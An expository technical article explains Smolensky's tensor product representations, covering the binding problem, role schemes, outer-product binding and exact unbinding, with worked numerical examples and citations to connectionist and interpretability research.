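# Tensor product representations: binding roles to fillers in vectors, and what symbolic processing they support

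## The problem of recording which symbol stands where in a vector

A tensor product representation (TPR) encodes a symbolic structure, such as a string of letters or the parse tree of a sentence, as a single vector, or list of numbers. Each symbol and each position in the structure has its own vector. The method multiplies each occupied position's vector by the vector of the symbol there and adds up the results. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist then at the University of Colorado, introduced it in 1987 and set it out in full in 1990. Its purpose is to let neural networks, which work on numbers, hold the kind of information that logic, grammar and programming languages express by arranging symbols.

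A neural network consists of many simple processing units. Each unit has a numerical activity, which it passes to other units over weighted connections. The state of the network at any moment is a list of these activities, one per unit. In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) defines a representation as a rule that assigns such a list to every structure in some class. The difficulty is finding a good rule for choosing which list should stand for a structure such as "cats chase dogs".

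### Why adding the words together fails

The easiest rule is to give each word a vector and add the vectors. Let "cats" be [2, 1], "chase" be [0, 3] and "dogs" be [1, −1]. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both become [3, 3], because the order in which vectors are added doesn't change their sum. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give other pairs that addition would not distinguish: 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, "If P, then Q" and "If Q, then P", and Lewis Carroll's "I breathe when I sleep" and "I sleep when I breathe".

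Much current work on the internals of language models still assumes that a network's state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) recommends this scheme for unordered sets of features, but it fails when arrangement matters. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, describe a small network that learns to reverse sequences, turning 2, 1, 7 into 7, 1, 2. If the network represented a sequence as a plain sum of number vectors, it could not distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1, so it could not do the task.

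Lost word order is one form of a more general difficulty, the *binding problem*. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, illustrate it with dots on a plane. Suppose one group of units encodes a dot's column and another its row. A single dot switches on one unit in each group, and these two units identify its position. Two dots, one at column 1, row 1 and the other at column 2, row 2, switch on four units. Dots at column 1, row 2 and column 2, row 1 would switch on the same four, so the code records which columns and rows are in use but not which column goes with which row.

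The problem arises even with one dot. Suppose a further unit should fire only for a dot at (1, 1) or (2, 2), and it fires when its weighted inputs add up to more than some threshold. The weights from column 1 and row 1 must together exceed the threshold, and so must those from column 2 and row 2, so all four weights add up to more than twice the threshold. The unwanted pairings, (1, 2) and (2, 1), use the same four weights, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold, and no choice of weights works.

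The problem arises in the brain, where separate populations of neurons respond to colour, orientation and motion, and also in artificial vision. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) recall an earlier experiment in which a model described one block of a grid puzzle as a triangle with an X inside, having mixed the contents of two neighbouring blocks. They then measured binding in Vision Transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and keep a vector for each patch plus one summary vector for the whole image. The summary vector held less than half of the information about which features belonged to the same object, while the patch vectors together held nearly all of it. In these networks, at least, much of the loss appears where several objects have to share one vector, which is the situation a TPR is meant for.

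### The linear algebra, with two numbers at a time

The *dimension* of a vector is the count of its numbers, so [2, 1] has dimension two. Storing several items in one vector by adding their vectors, as in [2, 1] + [1, −1] = [3, 0], is *superposition*. (Researchers who study the insides of networks often use that word more narrowly, for a network that encodes more features than its vectors have dimensions.)

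The *inner product* of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results into a single number. For [2, 1] and [1, −1] it is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. For [2, 1] and [−1, 2] it is 0, and two vectors whose inner product is 0 are *orthogonal*, or at right angles. A typical unit in a network first computes the inner product of its incoming activities and its connection weights, so a single unit can extract anything from a vector that an inner product can.

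Vectors are *linearly independent* when none of them is a weighted sum of the others. [1, 0] and [1, 1] are linearly independent, but adding [3, 2] makes the set dependent, because [3, 2] is the first vector plus twice the second. No three vectors of dimension two are linearly independent. Linear independence matters because it guarantees that different pairs of vectors have different sums. [1, 3] and [3, 1] add up to [4, 4], but so do [4, 0] and [0, 4], so anyone who finds [4, 4] in the network cannot tell which pair was added. Four linearly independent vectors would have given two different sums, but they would have needed at least four dimensions. Smolensky considers this a drawback of requiring linear independence, since n linearly independent patterns need a network of at least n units.

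The *outer product* of two vectors multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other and keeps all the results. For [2, 1] and [1, 3], it is a grid with the rows [2, 6] and [1, 3], which has one number for each pair of entries. "Tensor product" is a more general term that also covers products of three or more vectors.

A *filler* is an element of a structure, and a *role* is the position or function it occupies. In the fraction 3/7, the filler 3 occupies the role of numerator and the filler 7 occupies the role of denominator. A *binding* pairs one filler with one role. If [2, 1] is the filler vector for "cats" and [1, 3] is the role vector for "subject", the grid above encodes the binding of "cats" to "subject".

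### One unit per item, or a pattern over many

In the 1980s, connectionists, who modelled thought with neural networks, had two ways of encoding a symbol. A *local* code dedicates one unit to each item. A *distributed* code represents each item as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many items. With four on-off units, a local code can represent four items, while a distributed code can draw on sixteen patterns.

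Distributed codes also let a network generalize between similar items, because such items can have similar patterns. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from all the units active for "chimpanzee". Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network becomes more likely to output that gorillas like onions. A local code doesn't produce this generalization, because learning about chimpanzees doesn't change the gorilla unit's connections.

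NETtalk, a network from the same period that learned to pronounce written English, used both kinds of code. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, trained it to produce the speech sound of the middle letter in a seven-letter window. Its output code was distributed, with each sound represented by a pattern over 26 units. Twenty-one of these stood for features of articulation, such as voicing or vowel height, and five for stress and syllable boundaries. Its input code was local. Each of the seven letter slots had a group of 29 units, 26 for letters and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and exactly one unit in each group was on, so seven of the 203 input units were active at a time.

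### Registers, and their limits

NETtalk's input records order directly, with a separate group of units for each of its seven letter slots. The letter "a" in the third slot switches on a different unit from "a" in the fourth, so no two seven-letter strings share a code. Smolensky compares these groups to registers, the fixed storage locations of a conventional computer, and observes that the great majority of connectionist models held structured data this way. The separate "agent" and "patient" modules that Hinton and colleagues used for facts like "chimpanzees like onions" are also registers.

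In the 1987 conference paper *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, Smolensky lists three problems with the purely local version. It needs a unit for every combination of element and position, and most of these units are idle at any moment. It has a hard upper limit on the number of positions, and it doesn't give similar sequences similar codes. Putting a distributed pattern in each register, instead of a single active unit, deals with the first problem and part of the third. An early version of NETtalk did this, with units for visual features of letters such as a closed loop or an ascending line. Smolensky calls this arrangement *semi-local* because the fillers have distributed codes while each role still has its own pool of units.

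The number of registers is still a hard limit, so a network with seven registers holds seven letters perfectly but cannot hold an eighth. Sejnowski and Rosenberg chose seven for NETtalk partly because their computers could not train anything much larger, and they acknowledged that the narrow window cut off distant letters that matter for pronunciation and stress. The other remaining fault is that a network cannot treat neighbouring slots as alike, because they have no units in common. Whatever NETtalk learned about "a" in the third slot, it had to learn again for the fourth.

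NETtalk still reached 95% correct sounds on the 1,024 words of running speech it trained on and 78% on a further 439 words from the same speaker. Smolensky objects to registers partly on principle. If distributed codes give networks their power, it makes little sense to use them for symbols but not for positions. With distributed role vectors, adjacent positions can have similar patterns, and a network can exceed its comfortable capacity with gradually increasing confusion instead of a sudden stop. Smolensky concedes that in a purely linear network, where each activity is just a weighted sum of others, local, semi-local and distributed codes produce equivalent behaviour, with some qualifications about learning and the response to damage. The choice of code makes a deeper difference only when units are nonlinear, as they were in NETtalk and are in nearly all useful networks.

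### One vector for every pair

One solution that looks simpler is to keep addition but change which vectors are added. "Cats-as-subject" gets one vector, "cats-as-object" gets an unrelated one, and a sentence's code is the sum of the vectors for the pairs it contains. The two sentences about cats and dogs now get different codes.

The first objection to giving each pair of word and position its own vector is the number of vectors required. Ten thousand words and twenty grammatical positions make 200,000 pairs, whereas giving each word and each position its own vector takes only 10,020. Similarly, Hinton and colleagues calculated that two groups of 100 units can locate a dot on a 100-by-100 grid, while using one unit for each combination of column and row takes 10,000. Fodor and Pylyshyn point out in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that, with pairs like "John-agent" and "Mary-patient",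 the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally has the same code as the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Distinguishing the two requires features as specific as "agent of a loving of Mary", and the number of such features soon approaches the number of sentences in the language.

A large modern network could well hold 200,000 vectors, so their number alone is a weak objection for simple pairs. The second and more serious objection is that only human-written labels relate the vector for "cats-as-subject" to the one for "cats-as-object". A network trained on "scientist" only as an object would have no usable code for it as a subject, however many other subjects appeared in its training. For these reasons, McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to store pairs as unrelated units. Zhang and McCoy likewise conclude that a code has to build its combinations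 of position and content systematically.

Before Smolensky, Hinton and colleagues proposed that the pattern for a whole should be the sum of patterns for its identity-and-role combinations. They also proposed that the network should be able to generate each combined pattern from separate identity and role patterns, and to recover those two patterns from it. They drew a possible circuit for this but gave no general mathematical rule for combining the patterns, whereas Smolensky used the outer product.

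### The papers of 1987 and 1990

The conference paper summarized a longer technical report from the same year, and the 1990 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* supplied the definitions and proofs. Both papers were part of a debate over whether neural networks should replace symbolic models of the mind or merely implement them. Smolensky hoped instead to bring the sources of symbolic computation's power into networks without its brittleness. By Smolensky's account, the work began as a reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim that networks lack the structured representations thinking requires, although their article was not published until 1988.

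Given any class of structures that can be described as fillers in roles, and a vector for each filler and each role, the method produces one vector for each structure. All the structures share a single set of units, and every unit may help to encode every part. If each role has one filler and the role vectors in use are linearly independent, a simple linear operation recovers every filler exactly. NETtalk's seven slots are the special case in which every filler vector and every role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Smolensky offered the method as a way networks could hold symbolic structure. Whether ordinary networks arrive at it through training is a separate hypothesis, which McCoy and colleagues took up much later. The main worry about the method is that it needs a unit for every pairing of a filler unit with a role unit, and Smolensky's 1990 article lists the "potentially prohibitive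 growth" in their number among the problems it leaves open.

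## Choosing roles and fillers and binding them with outer products

Building a tensor product representation takes two steps. The first is to describe each structure as a set of role-filler bindings, which involves no numbers. The second is to turn each binding into an outer product and add the products. The order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so the roles have to encode all the information about arrangement.

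### Role schemes and how to test them

A *role scheme*, which Smolensky calls a role decomposition, consists of a set of fillers, a set of roles, and a rule that determines which fillers occupy which roles in each structure of a given class. The *positional* scheme for strings uses the letters of the alphabet as fillers and "first letter", "second letter" and so on as roles. It describes the string aba by the bindings a/1, b/2 and a/3, where a/1 means that a occupies the first position. The fourth and later positions are empty.

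Smolensky defines two properties of role schemes. A scheme is *faithful* if no two structures in the class have the same set of bindings. It has *single-valued roles* if no structure has two different fillers in one role. The positional scheme has both properties, even for strings of unlimited length, though it then needs infinitely many roles. A scheme that gives every element the same role, "present", has neither. This scheme is a bag of words, and it amounts to adding up the word vectors, which loses their order.

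An unfaithful scheme loses information before anything is encoded as a vector, so no choice of vectors can recover it. Allowing a role to have several fillers is a less serious problem, because the set of bindings may still identify the structure. However, looking up such a role returns a mixture of its fillers.

### Four schemes for one sentence

The table shows four role schemes applied to "the spy helped the poet", an example sentence from McCoy and colleagues. In the neighbour row, "the _ helped" is the role of a word directly between "the" and "helped".

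| Role scheme | the | spy | helped | the | poet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
| Both ends | 1st, and 5th from end | 2nd, and 4th from end | 3rd, and 3rd from end | 4th, and 2nd from end | 5th, and last |
| One neighbour each side | start _ spy | the _ helped | spy _ the | helped _ poet | the _ end |
| Syntactic | subject's article | subject noun | verb | object's article | object noun |

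Inserting "polite" into "the spy helped the poet" to make "the polite spy helped the poet" gives every word after "polite" a new role under the positional scheme. Under the both-ends scheme, all five original words get new roles, because each role depends on the length of the sentence. Under the neighbour scheme, only the first "the" and "spy" change roles. Under the syntactic scheme, no original word changes role, so whatever a network has learned about "poet" as the object noun still applies.

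Strings of up to n elements need only n positional roles, and early networks used these roles more than any other kind. Their weakness is that an element looks like a different one when it moves to another position. *Convolutional Neural Networks Trained to Identify Words Provide a Surprisingly Good Account* (2023) illustrates this with CAT and ACT, which share only their final T when each letter has a numbered slot.

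Counting from both ends takes more roles. Strings of up to six letters need 21, one for each position in a string of each length. But the roles identify the last letter as directly as the first, which helps with any task that depends on endings. The scheme can also express everything that counting from the left can, because a network can give the same vector to all roles with the same left-hand position. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people encode the positions of letters in spellings from both ends. *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks* (2024) describes artificial networks in which some units respond to a letter's place relative to the start of a word and others to its place relative to the end. These units appear to detect a letter shape together with the blank space on one side of it.

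The neighbour scheme is unfaithful even for short strings. The strings aaa and aaaa have the same three bindings, which put a in the roles "start _ a", "a _ a" and "a _ end". Both middle letters of aaaa are an a between two others, and a set counts a repeated member once. Adding a binding once per occurrence would separate these two strings, but not abcabdab and abdabcab, which contain the same letters in the same contexts equally often. With k neighbours on each side, the scheme is faithful for strings of up to 2k + 1 elements, so two neighbours on each side are enough for five letters. McCoy and colleagues also used a version with only the preceding word as the role, and kept it faithful by never repeating a word within a list.

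Neighbour roles are not single-valued either, since in abaca both b and c fill the role "between two a's". Twenty-six letters and a boundary marker also make 27 × 27 = 729 roles, and the number grows with the square of the vocabulary. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) left neighbour roles out of their sentence experiments because there would be too many.

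Even so, neighbour roles suit tasks whose rules depend on context. Smolensky's example is the English past tense. The regular ending is a separate syllable after a *d* or *t* sound ("weeded"), a *d* sound after other voiced sounds ("buzzed"), and a *t* sound after the rest ("bussed"). The rule depends on the verb's last sound, whose neighbour role always has the word boundary on its right. If positions count from the left, the last sound is third in "weed" and fifth in "blend", so a network has to learn the rule separately for each length. Counting from the end would also solve this problem, but Smolensky's broader point is that many regularities in language, especially in its sounds, depend on what is next to what.

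In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland used neighbour roles in a network that learned to turn verb stems into past tenses. The network represented sounds and their neighbours by phonetic features, such as voiced or nasal, so it could learn a regularity for all voiced sounds at once. The model drew heavy criticism, and Smolensky acknowledges that much of it concerned the properties of this role scheme.

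Syntactic roles suit rules that refer to grammar. One of McCoy and colleagues' tasks is to put sentences into the present tense, including "The important detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tall detective." The correct verb is the singular "recognizes", which agrees with "detective", even though the plural "astronauts" comes just before it. A rule about subjects and verbs handles this directly, even though the distance between the two varies from sentence to sentence. However, the sentence has to be parsed first. The roles may also be too coarse. McCoy and colleagues define a word's syntactic role as the chain of grammatical relations that links it to the root of the sentence, usually the main verb. Both adjectives in "the polite old spy" then have the same role, so the scheme does not distinguish the phrase from "the old polite spy".

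The right role scheme therefore depends on the task, and if a network has learned its own code, which scheme it uses is a hypothesis to test. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (2019) compares six hand-designed schemes, including one based on positions in a tree, with schemes that a second network learns.

### The formula and a worked example

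Once the role scheme is fixed, each filler and each role needs a vector. If f_i is the vector of the filler in binding i, and r_i is the vector of its role, the tensor product representation of the whole structure is

T = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i

where ⊗ is the outer product and the sum runs over all the bindings in the structure. T is a grid with one row for each number in a filler vector and one column for each number in a role vector. The entry in row m and column n is

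T[m, n] = Σ_i f_i[m] × r_i[n].

To encode the string ab by position, let the filler vectors be f_a = (1, 2) and f_b = (3, −1), and the role vectors r_1 = (1, 0) and r_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The binding of a to the first position is the grid with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0). The binding of b to the second has rows (1.8, 2.4) and (−0.6, −0.8). Adding them gives

T = f_a ⊗ r_1 + f_b ⊗ r_2, with rows (2.8, 2.4) and (1.4, −0.8).

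The top left entry, for example, is 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8. A network would hold these four numbers as the activities of four *binding units*, one for each pairing of a filler unit with a role unit. The string ba has the rows (3.6, 0.8) and (0.2, 1.6), so the code distinguishes the two orders. The right-hand column of ab comes from b alone, but the left-hand column mixes both letters, so separating them takes a further calculation.

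An encoding is faithful if different structures have different vectors and none has the zero vector. A faithful role scheme does not guarantee this. Suppose the third position had the role vector r_1 + r_2 = (1.6, 0.8). Putting a in the first two positions would then give the same grid as putting a in the third. The strings aab and bba would both become (f_a + f_b) ⊗ (1.6, 0.8), although the positional scheme gives them different bindings. Linearly independent role vectors prevent such collisions if the role scheme is faithful, its roles are single-valued and every filler has its own nonzero vector.

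The formula is also quite restrictive. Each binding adds the same grid to the total whatever else is in the structure, so encodings have to obey certain equations. McCoy and colleagues give an example for roles that count from the left: the vector for QMZ, minus the vector for QS, plus the vector for VS, must equal the vector for VMZ. The Q's and S's cancel, leaving V first, M second and Z third. With both-ends roles the equation generally fails, because the first letter of a three-letter string has a different role from the first letter of a two-letter string. A network whose vectors violate the equation cannot be using a TPR with roles that count from the left, even if it does its task well.

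A role vector can be an outer product too. The vowel in "weed" has the neighbour role "w _ d", and Smolensky represents that role as the outer product of the vectors for w and d. The complete binding is a three-way product, w ⊗ i ⊗ d, where i is the vector for the vowel. It has one number for every combination of a feature of the preceding sound, a feature of the vowel and a feature of the following sound. Rumelhart and McClelland's network had this form, but they kept only 460 of the combinations to save units.

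The same device answers the objection that relations, such as "a is to the left of b", describe many structures more naturally than roles do. "To the left of b" is a role that a occupies, and its vector can be the product of a vector for "left of" and the vector for b. Binding a to this role then represents the relation as a three-way product of the vectors for "left of", a and b. Smolensky concludes that describing a structure by relations is a special case of describing it by roles and fillers.

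### Registers and other special cases

A *one-hot* vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the role vectors in the running example are the one-hot vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the grid for ab has rows (1, 3) and (2, −1). Its first column is f_a and its second is f_b, so each position has its own pair of units. These pairs are the registers of earlier networks. If the filler vectors are also one-hot, each column contains a single 1, in the row of the letter at that position, as in NETtalk's input.

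The same formula gives purely local, semi-local or fully distributed codes, depending on the vectors used. McClelland and Rumelhart's model of how people perceive letters in four-letter words contains two of these codes. At its lowest level, each position has a group of units for the line segments that make up letters, which is a semi-local code. At the next level, each position has one unit per letter, which is a purely local code. Smolensky shows that nearly all earlier connectionist codes for structured objects are special cases of the formula, although some, like the past-tense network, leave out part of the grid.

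Distributed role vectors make bindings at different positions resemble one another. The inner product of two bindings equals the inner product of their fillers times the inner product of their roles. For "a in first position" and "a in second position", the result is 5 × 0.6 = 3, while the inner product of either binding with itself is 5. With one-hot roles, the result would be 0, which is why NETtalk had to learn about each slot separately.

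Smolensky uses speech as an example of a distributed role. A network encodes the role, a moment in time, as a peak of activity over a row of five units. It encodes the filler, the energy of the sound at that moment, as a peak over a column of four. Their outer product is a peak on a four-by-five grid, like a blurred point on a graph of energy against time. Nearby moments have overlapping peaks, and a moment between two units, such as 4.2, has its own peak. A network can also mark position by changing the size and direction of the role vector, as one trained on spoken words does in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026).

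### When the choice of code makes a difference

The running example's grid contains the same information as the register grid with rows (1, 3) and (2, −1). Its first column is the first register plus 0.6 times the second, and its second column is 0.8 times the second register. Dividing the second column by 0.8 recovers the second register, and subtracting 0.6 times that register from the first column recovers the first. The conversion is a linear change of coordinates, and it is reversible whenever the role vectors are linearly independent.

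If every unit in a network computes only a weighted sum, the change of coordinates doesn't affect what the network can compute. A network that reads registers can produce identical outputs from the distributed grid once its weights are adjusted for the conversion. Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, therefore treats the units of a network as one choice of axes for an abstract vector space. When McCoy and colleagues compare TPRs with trained networks, they allow for a similar change by multiplying the whole grid by a matrix and adding a constant vector. This can stretch, rotate and shift the code, and they allow it because a network's code need not line up with axes that a human would choose.

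The equivalence has exceptions even between linear networks. Destroying the top right unit of the register grid removes the first number of *b* and leaves *a* intact, but destroying the same unit in the distributed grid distorts the first number of both letters. Smolensky notes that the choice of code also affects what a network can learn through the usual local procedures, which adjust each connection using the signals available there, including any error signal.

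Nonlinear units break the equivalence because they operate on each activity separately. Suppose each unit replaces a negative activity with zero, as units in many current networks do. In the register grid, this changes b from (3, −1) to (3, 0) and leaves a unchanged. In the distributed grid, it changes −0.8 to 0, and converting the result back to registers gives (3, 0) for b and (1, 1.4) for a, which started as (1, 2), so both letters have changed.

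### How a network can form the products

In many applications, researchers can compute the bindings from the formula instead of having a network do it. For example, to train a network to parse sentences, they can compute the TPRs of the sentences and their parse trees and use them as inputs and target outputs. A network that builds new structures, however, needs a way to multiply two activities, which a unit that only sums its weighted inputs cannot do.

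Smolensky uses *sigma-pi units*, which multiply the inputs that arrive at each site and add the products from all their sites. Each binding unit receives one connection from a filler unit and one from a role unit at the same site. In the running example, setting the two filler units to (1, 2) and the two role units to (1, 0) gives the four binding units the values of f_a ⊗ r_1. If the binding units accumulate activity over time, then changing the filler units to (3, −1) and the role units to (0.6, 0.8) adds the second binding to the first.

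The alternative is to bind in parallel. A network with N sets of filler and role units can form N bindings at once if every binding unit has N sites. It can also combine parallel and sequential binding by adding N bindings at each step. The number of bindings it can form at once is therefore separate from the number it can hold, which depends mainly on how many role units each set has. In registers, the two numbers are usually linked because each slot has its own units and input. Smolensky thinks the separation fits human perception better. People hold a rich visual scene in mind, but in any period of about 50 milliseconds they can bind properties to locations in only a small part of it.

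### The same grid as a set of connection weights

A network could instead store role-filler pairs in its connections. Suppose every role unit has a connection to every filler unit, with all weights starting at zero. *Hebbian learning* increases the weight between two units by the product of their activities. Presenting r_1 together with f_a adds f_a[m] × r_1[n] to the weight from role unit n to filler unit m, and presenting r_2 together with f_b adds f_b[m] × r_2[n]. The resulting table of weights has rows (2.8, 2.4) and (1.4, −0.8), which is T.

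A TPR is therefore a Hebbian memory that associates roles with fillers, stored in activities instead of weights. Putting a role vector on the role units of such a memory produces approximately its filler on the filler units, and exactly its filler if the role vectors are orthogonal and have length 1. Smolensky still prefers to treat the numbers as activities, because a TPR is meant to let a network process a structure as a whole, and looking up one role at a time is only one of its uses. The numbers could also serve as both activities and weights. In a scheme McClelland had proposed, the activities of some units set the weights between others, so the binding units could both hold a structure and act as the connections from roles to fillers.

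The comparison with learning rules also led Smolensky to consider replacing T with the weights learned by the Widrow–Hoff rule. This rule changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, and its weights retrieve every filler exactly as long as the role vectors are linearly independent. But these weights are harder to write down and analyse, and the rule needs repeated presentations of all the pairs in a structure, whereas a network that sums outer products can add each binding once, without reference to the others.

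## Recovering a filler exactly

The grid for the string ab has rows (2.8, 2.4) and (1.4, −0.8). *Unbinding* recovers the filler of a chosen role from such a grid T by multiplying T by a vector u that has as many numbers as a role vector. Each number in the result, T u, is the inner product of u with one row of the grid, so T u has as many numbers as a filler vector. With the right u for a role, T u is exactly that role's filler.

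### The theorem and its proof

Smolensky's Theorem 3.1 applies when the roles are single-valued and the vectors of the roles occupied in the structure are linearly independent. For every occupied role, there is then an operation that turns the structure's TPR into the exact vector of that role's filler.

To prove it, take one binding, f_j ⊗ r_j. Row m of its grid is r_j times the number f_j[m], so the inner product of that row with u is f_j[m] × (r_j · u), where the dot stands for the inner product. Unbinding therefore turns the whole binding into f_j times the single number r_j · u. Unbinding a sum of grids gives the sum of the results, so

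T u = Σ_j (r_j · u) f_j.

For any u, the result is a weighted sum of the fillers. To get f_i alone, u must have an inner product of 1 with r_i and 0 with every other role vector. Such a vector is the *unbinding vector* of role i, written u_i.

The vector u_i exists because the role vectors are linearly independent. This means r_i is not a weighted sum of the other role vectors, so subtracting the closest such sum from r_i leaves a nonzero remainder p. Since p is orthogonal to all the other role vectors and r_i · p equals p · p, dividing p by p · p gives u_i. Mathematicians call the set of unbinding vectors the *dual basis* of the role vectors.

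In the running example, r_1 = (1, 0) and r_2 = (0.6, 0.8). The multiple of r_2 closest to r_1 is (0.36, 0.48), which leaves p = (0.64, −0.48), with p · p = 0.64. Dividing gives u_1 = (1, −0.75), and the same steps for r_2 give u_2 = (0, 1.25). Then

T u_1 = (2.8 − 1.8, 1.4 + 0.6) = (1, 2) = f_a

T u_2 = (3, −1) = f_b.

The proof uses no property of the fillers. They can be similar or even linearly dependent, so a network can give related words similar vectors and still recover each filler exactly.

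The theorem requires independence only among the roles that a particular structure occupies, but the unbinding vectors then depend on which roles those are. Suppose again that a third position has the role vector r_1 + r_2 = (1.6, 0.8). A structure with a in the first position, b in the third and nothing in the second meets the theorem's conditions. The unbinding vector for its first position is (1, −2). The earlier vector (1, −0.75) would return f_a + f_b, because its inner product with (1.6, 0.8) is 1. If we don't know in advance which positions are occupied, we need the role vectors of all possible positions to be independent. One fixed set of unbinding vectors then works for every structure, and unbinding an empty role returns the zero vector.

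### The matrix form

Let R be the matrix whose columns are the role vectors. If there are as many roles as dimensions, the unbinding vectors are the rows of the inverse of R. In the example, R has rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and its inverse has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25).

If the role vectors have more dimensions than there are roles, R has no ordinary inverse, but it has many *left inverses*, matrices that give the identity when they multiply R from the left. For example, with role vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), any vector (1, −0.75, c) is an unbinding vector for the first role. The *pseudoinverse*, (RᵀR)⁻¹Rᵀ, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns exchanged, gives the shortest unbinding vector, which here has c = 0.

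Sun, Pagnucco and Song (2024), in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products*, use a left inverse to unbind codes for images. The roles are properties such as floor colour and object shape, and the fillers are values such as magenta and oblong. Unbinding each role in turn recovers the full description of an image, although no part of the code represents only floor colour.

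### Using the role vector itself

Computing unbinding vectors takes work, and the vector of one role changes when the set of other roles changes. Smolensky also defines *self-addressing unbinding*, which uses r_i in place of u_i. It works for any set of role vectors, independent or not, but the result is usually a mixture. For the first letter of ab,

T r_1 = (2.8, 1.4) = f_a + 0.6 f_b.

The general result follows from setting u = r_i in the formula for T u. The correct filler has the weight r_i · r_i, and each wrong filler f_j has the weight r_j · r_i. The *intrusion* of role j into role i is the second weight divided by the first:

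(r_j · r_i) / (r_i · r_i) = cos θ × (length of r_j) / (length of r_i),

where θ is the angle between the two role vectors. In the example both lengths are 1, so the intrusion equals the cosine, 0.6, in both directions. Doubling r_2 to (1.2, 1.6) would leave the angle unchanged but raise the intrusion of the second role into the first to 1.2, so the result would contain more of the wrong letter than of the right one. The intrusion of the first role into the second would fall to 0.3.

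If the role vectors are orthogonal, every cosine between them is 0 and self-addressing returns only the correct filler, multiplied by r_i · r_i. If they also have length 1, which makes them *orthonormal*, that factor is 1 and each role vector is its own unbinding vector. Orthonormal vectors need not be one-hot. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) are orthonormal, and every number in a grid built from them can carry information about both fillers, so exact recovery by self-addressing doesn't require separate registers. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly orthogonal, which makes self-addressing a practical approximation when there are too many roles for their vectors to be linearly independent.

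Qiu (2023), in *Tensor Products and Hyperdimensional Computing*, states a stronger requirement as a theorem: unbinding that is linear in its inputs can be error-free only if the vectors are orthogonal. The running example contradicts this, since r_1 and r_2 have an inner product of 0.6 and both letters are recovered exactly. The claim fails even when unbinding takes the role vector itself as input, as Qiu's operation does. The matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (−0.75, 2.125) turns r_1 into u_1 and r_2 into u_2, so an operation that applies this matrix and then unbinds is linear in both inputs and makes no error. The proof mistakenly lets unbinding with the wrong role return the filler, but error-free unbinding must return zero in that case. Orthogonality is necessary for plain self-addressing but not for unbinding in general.

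### Why dependent roles rule out exact recovery

Linear independence is necessary if the fillers can be any vectors. Suppose the role vectors are dependent, so that some numbers c_i, not all zero, satisfy Σ_i c_i r_i = 0. Choose any nonzero vector g and let the filler of role i be c_i g. The TPR of this structure is

Σ_i (c_i g) ⊗ r_i = g ⊗ (Σ_i c_i r_i) = 0.

If the role vectors are linearly dependent, some structure with nonzero fillers has the same code as an empty one. For example, if the third role vector is r_1 + r_2, the fillers g, g and −g in the three positions cancel. Adding these fillers to those of any other structure leaves its code unchanged, so no procedure, linear or not, can distinguish the original structure from the altered one by their code.

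When fillers come from a fixed alphabet, dependent roles can still give every string a different code, because the fillers that cancel may not be in the alphabet. For example, the one-dimensional roles r_1 = (1) and r_2 = (2) are dependent. With the same letters as before, aa becomes (3, 6), ab becomes (7, 0), ba becomes (5, 3) and bb becomes (9, −3). All four codes differ, so a lookup table could decode them. But the code for ba is halfway between those for aa and ab, so a linear operation that returned f_a as the first letter of both aa and ab would also return f_a for ba, whose first letter is b. No linear operation can therefore recover the first letter of all four strings.

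The converse also sets a minimum size for the grid. Independent vectors for n roles need at least n dimensions, so with fillers of dimension d the grid has at least n × d numbers. No linear code that allows exact recovery can be smaller, because n unrestricted fillers contain n × d free numbers and a linear code with fewer must send some nonzero set of fillers to zero. For d orthonormal vectors that can appear on either side of a binding, Qiu proves that the smallest code allowing exact linear unbinding from both sides has d² numbers and is the tensor product, up to a reversible linear change of coordinates.

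### Exact algebra and safe computation

The theorem holds whether the role vectors are barely independent or at right angles. In a computer or a brain, however, the difference matters a lot because the numbers in the grid are never perfectly accurate.

If two role vectors r_1 and r_2 have length 1 and are at an angle θ, the unbinding vector u_1 must be orthogonal to r_2 and have an inner product of 1 with r_1. The shortest such vector lies in the plane of the two role vectors, at an angle of 90° − θ to r_1, so its inner product with r_1 is its length times sin θ. Its length is therefore 1/sin θ, which is 1.25 when cos θ is 0.6 and about 7.1 when cos θ is 0.99.

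If noise adds a grid N to T, unbinding returns f_i + N u_i. When the errors in N are independent and have the same typical size, each recovered number is typically off by that size times the length of u_i. For example, if the cosine between r_1 and r_2 is 0.6 and the top right entry of T is too large by 0.1, the first number of a comes out as 0.925 instead of 1. Moving r_2 to about (0.99, 0.14) changes u_1 to about (1, −7.02), and with the same error the first number comes out as about 0.3.

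Self-addressing doesn't magnify noise when the role vectors have length 1, but it mixes the other fillers into the result. When the cosine between the two role vectors is 0.99, it returns f_a + 0.99 f_b, which is useless for telling the letters apart. In this example, exact unbinding has the lower average squared error until the typical error in each entry of the grid exceeds about 0.3.

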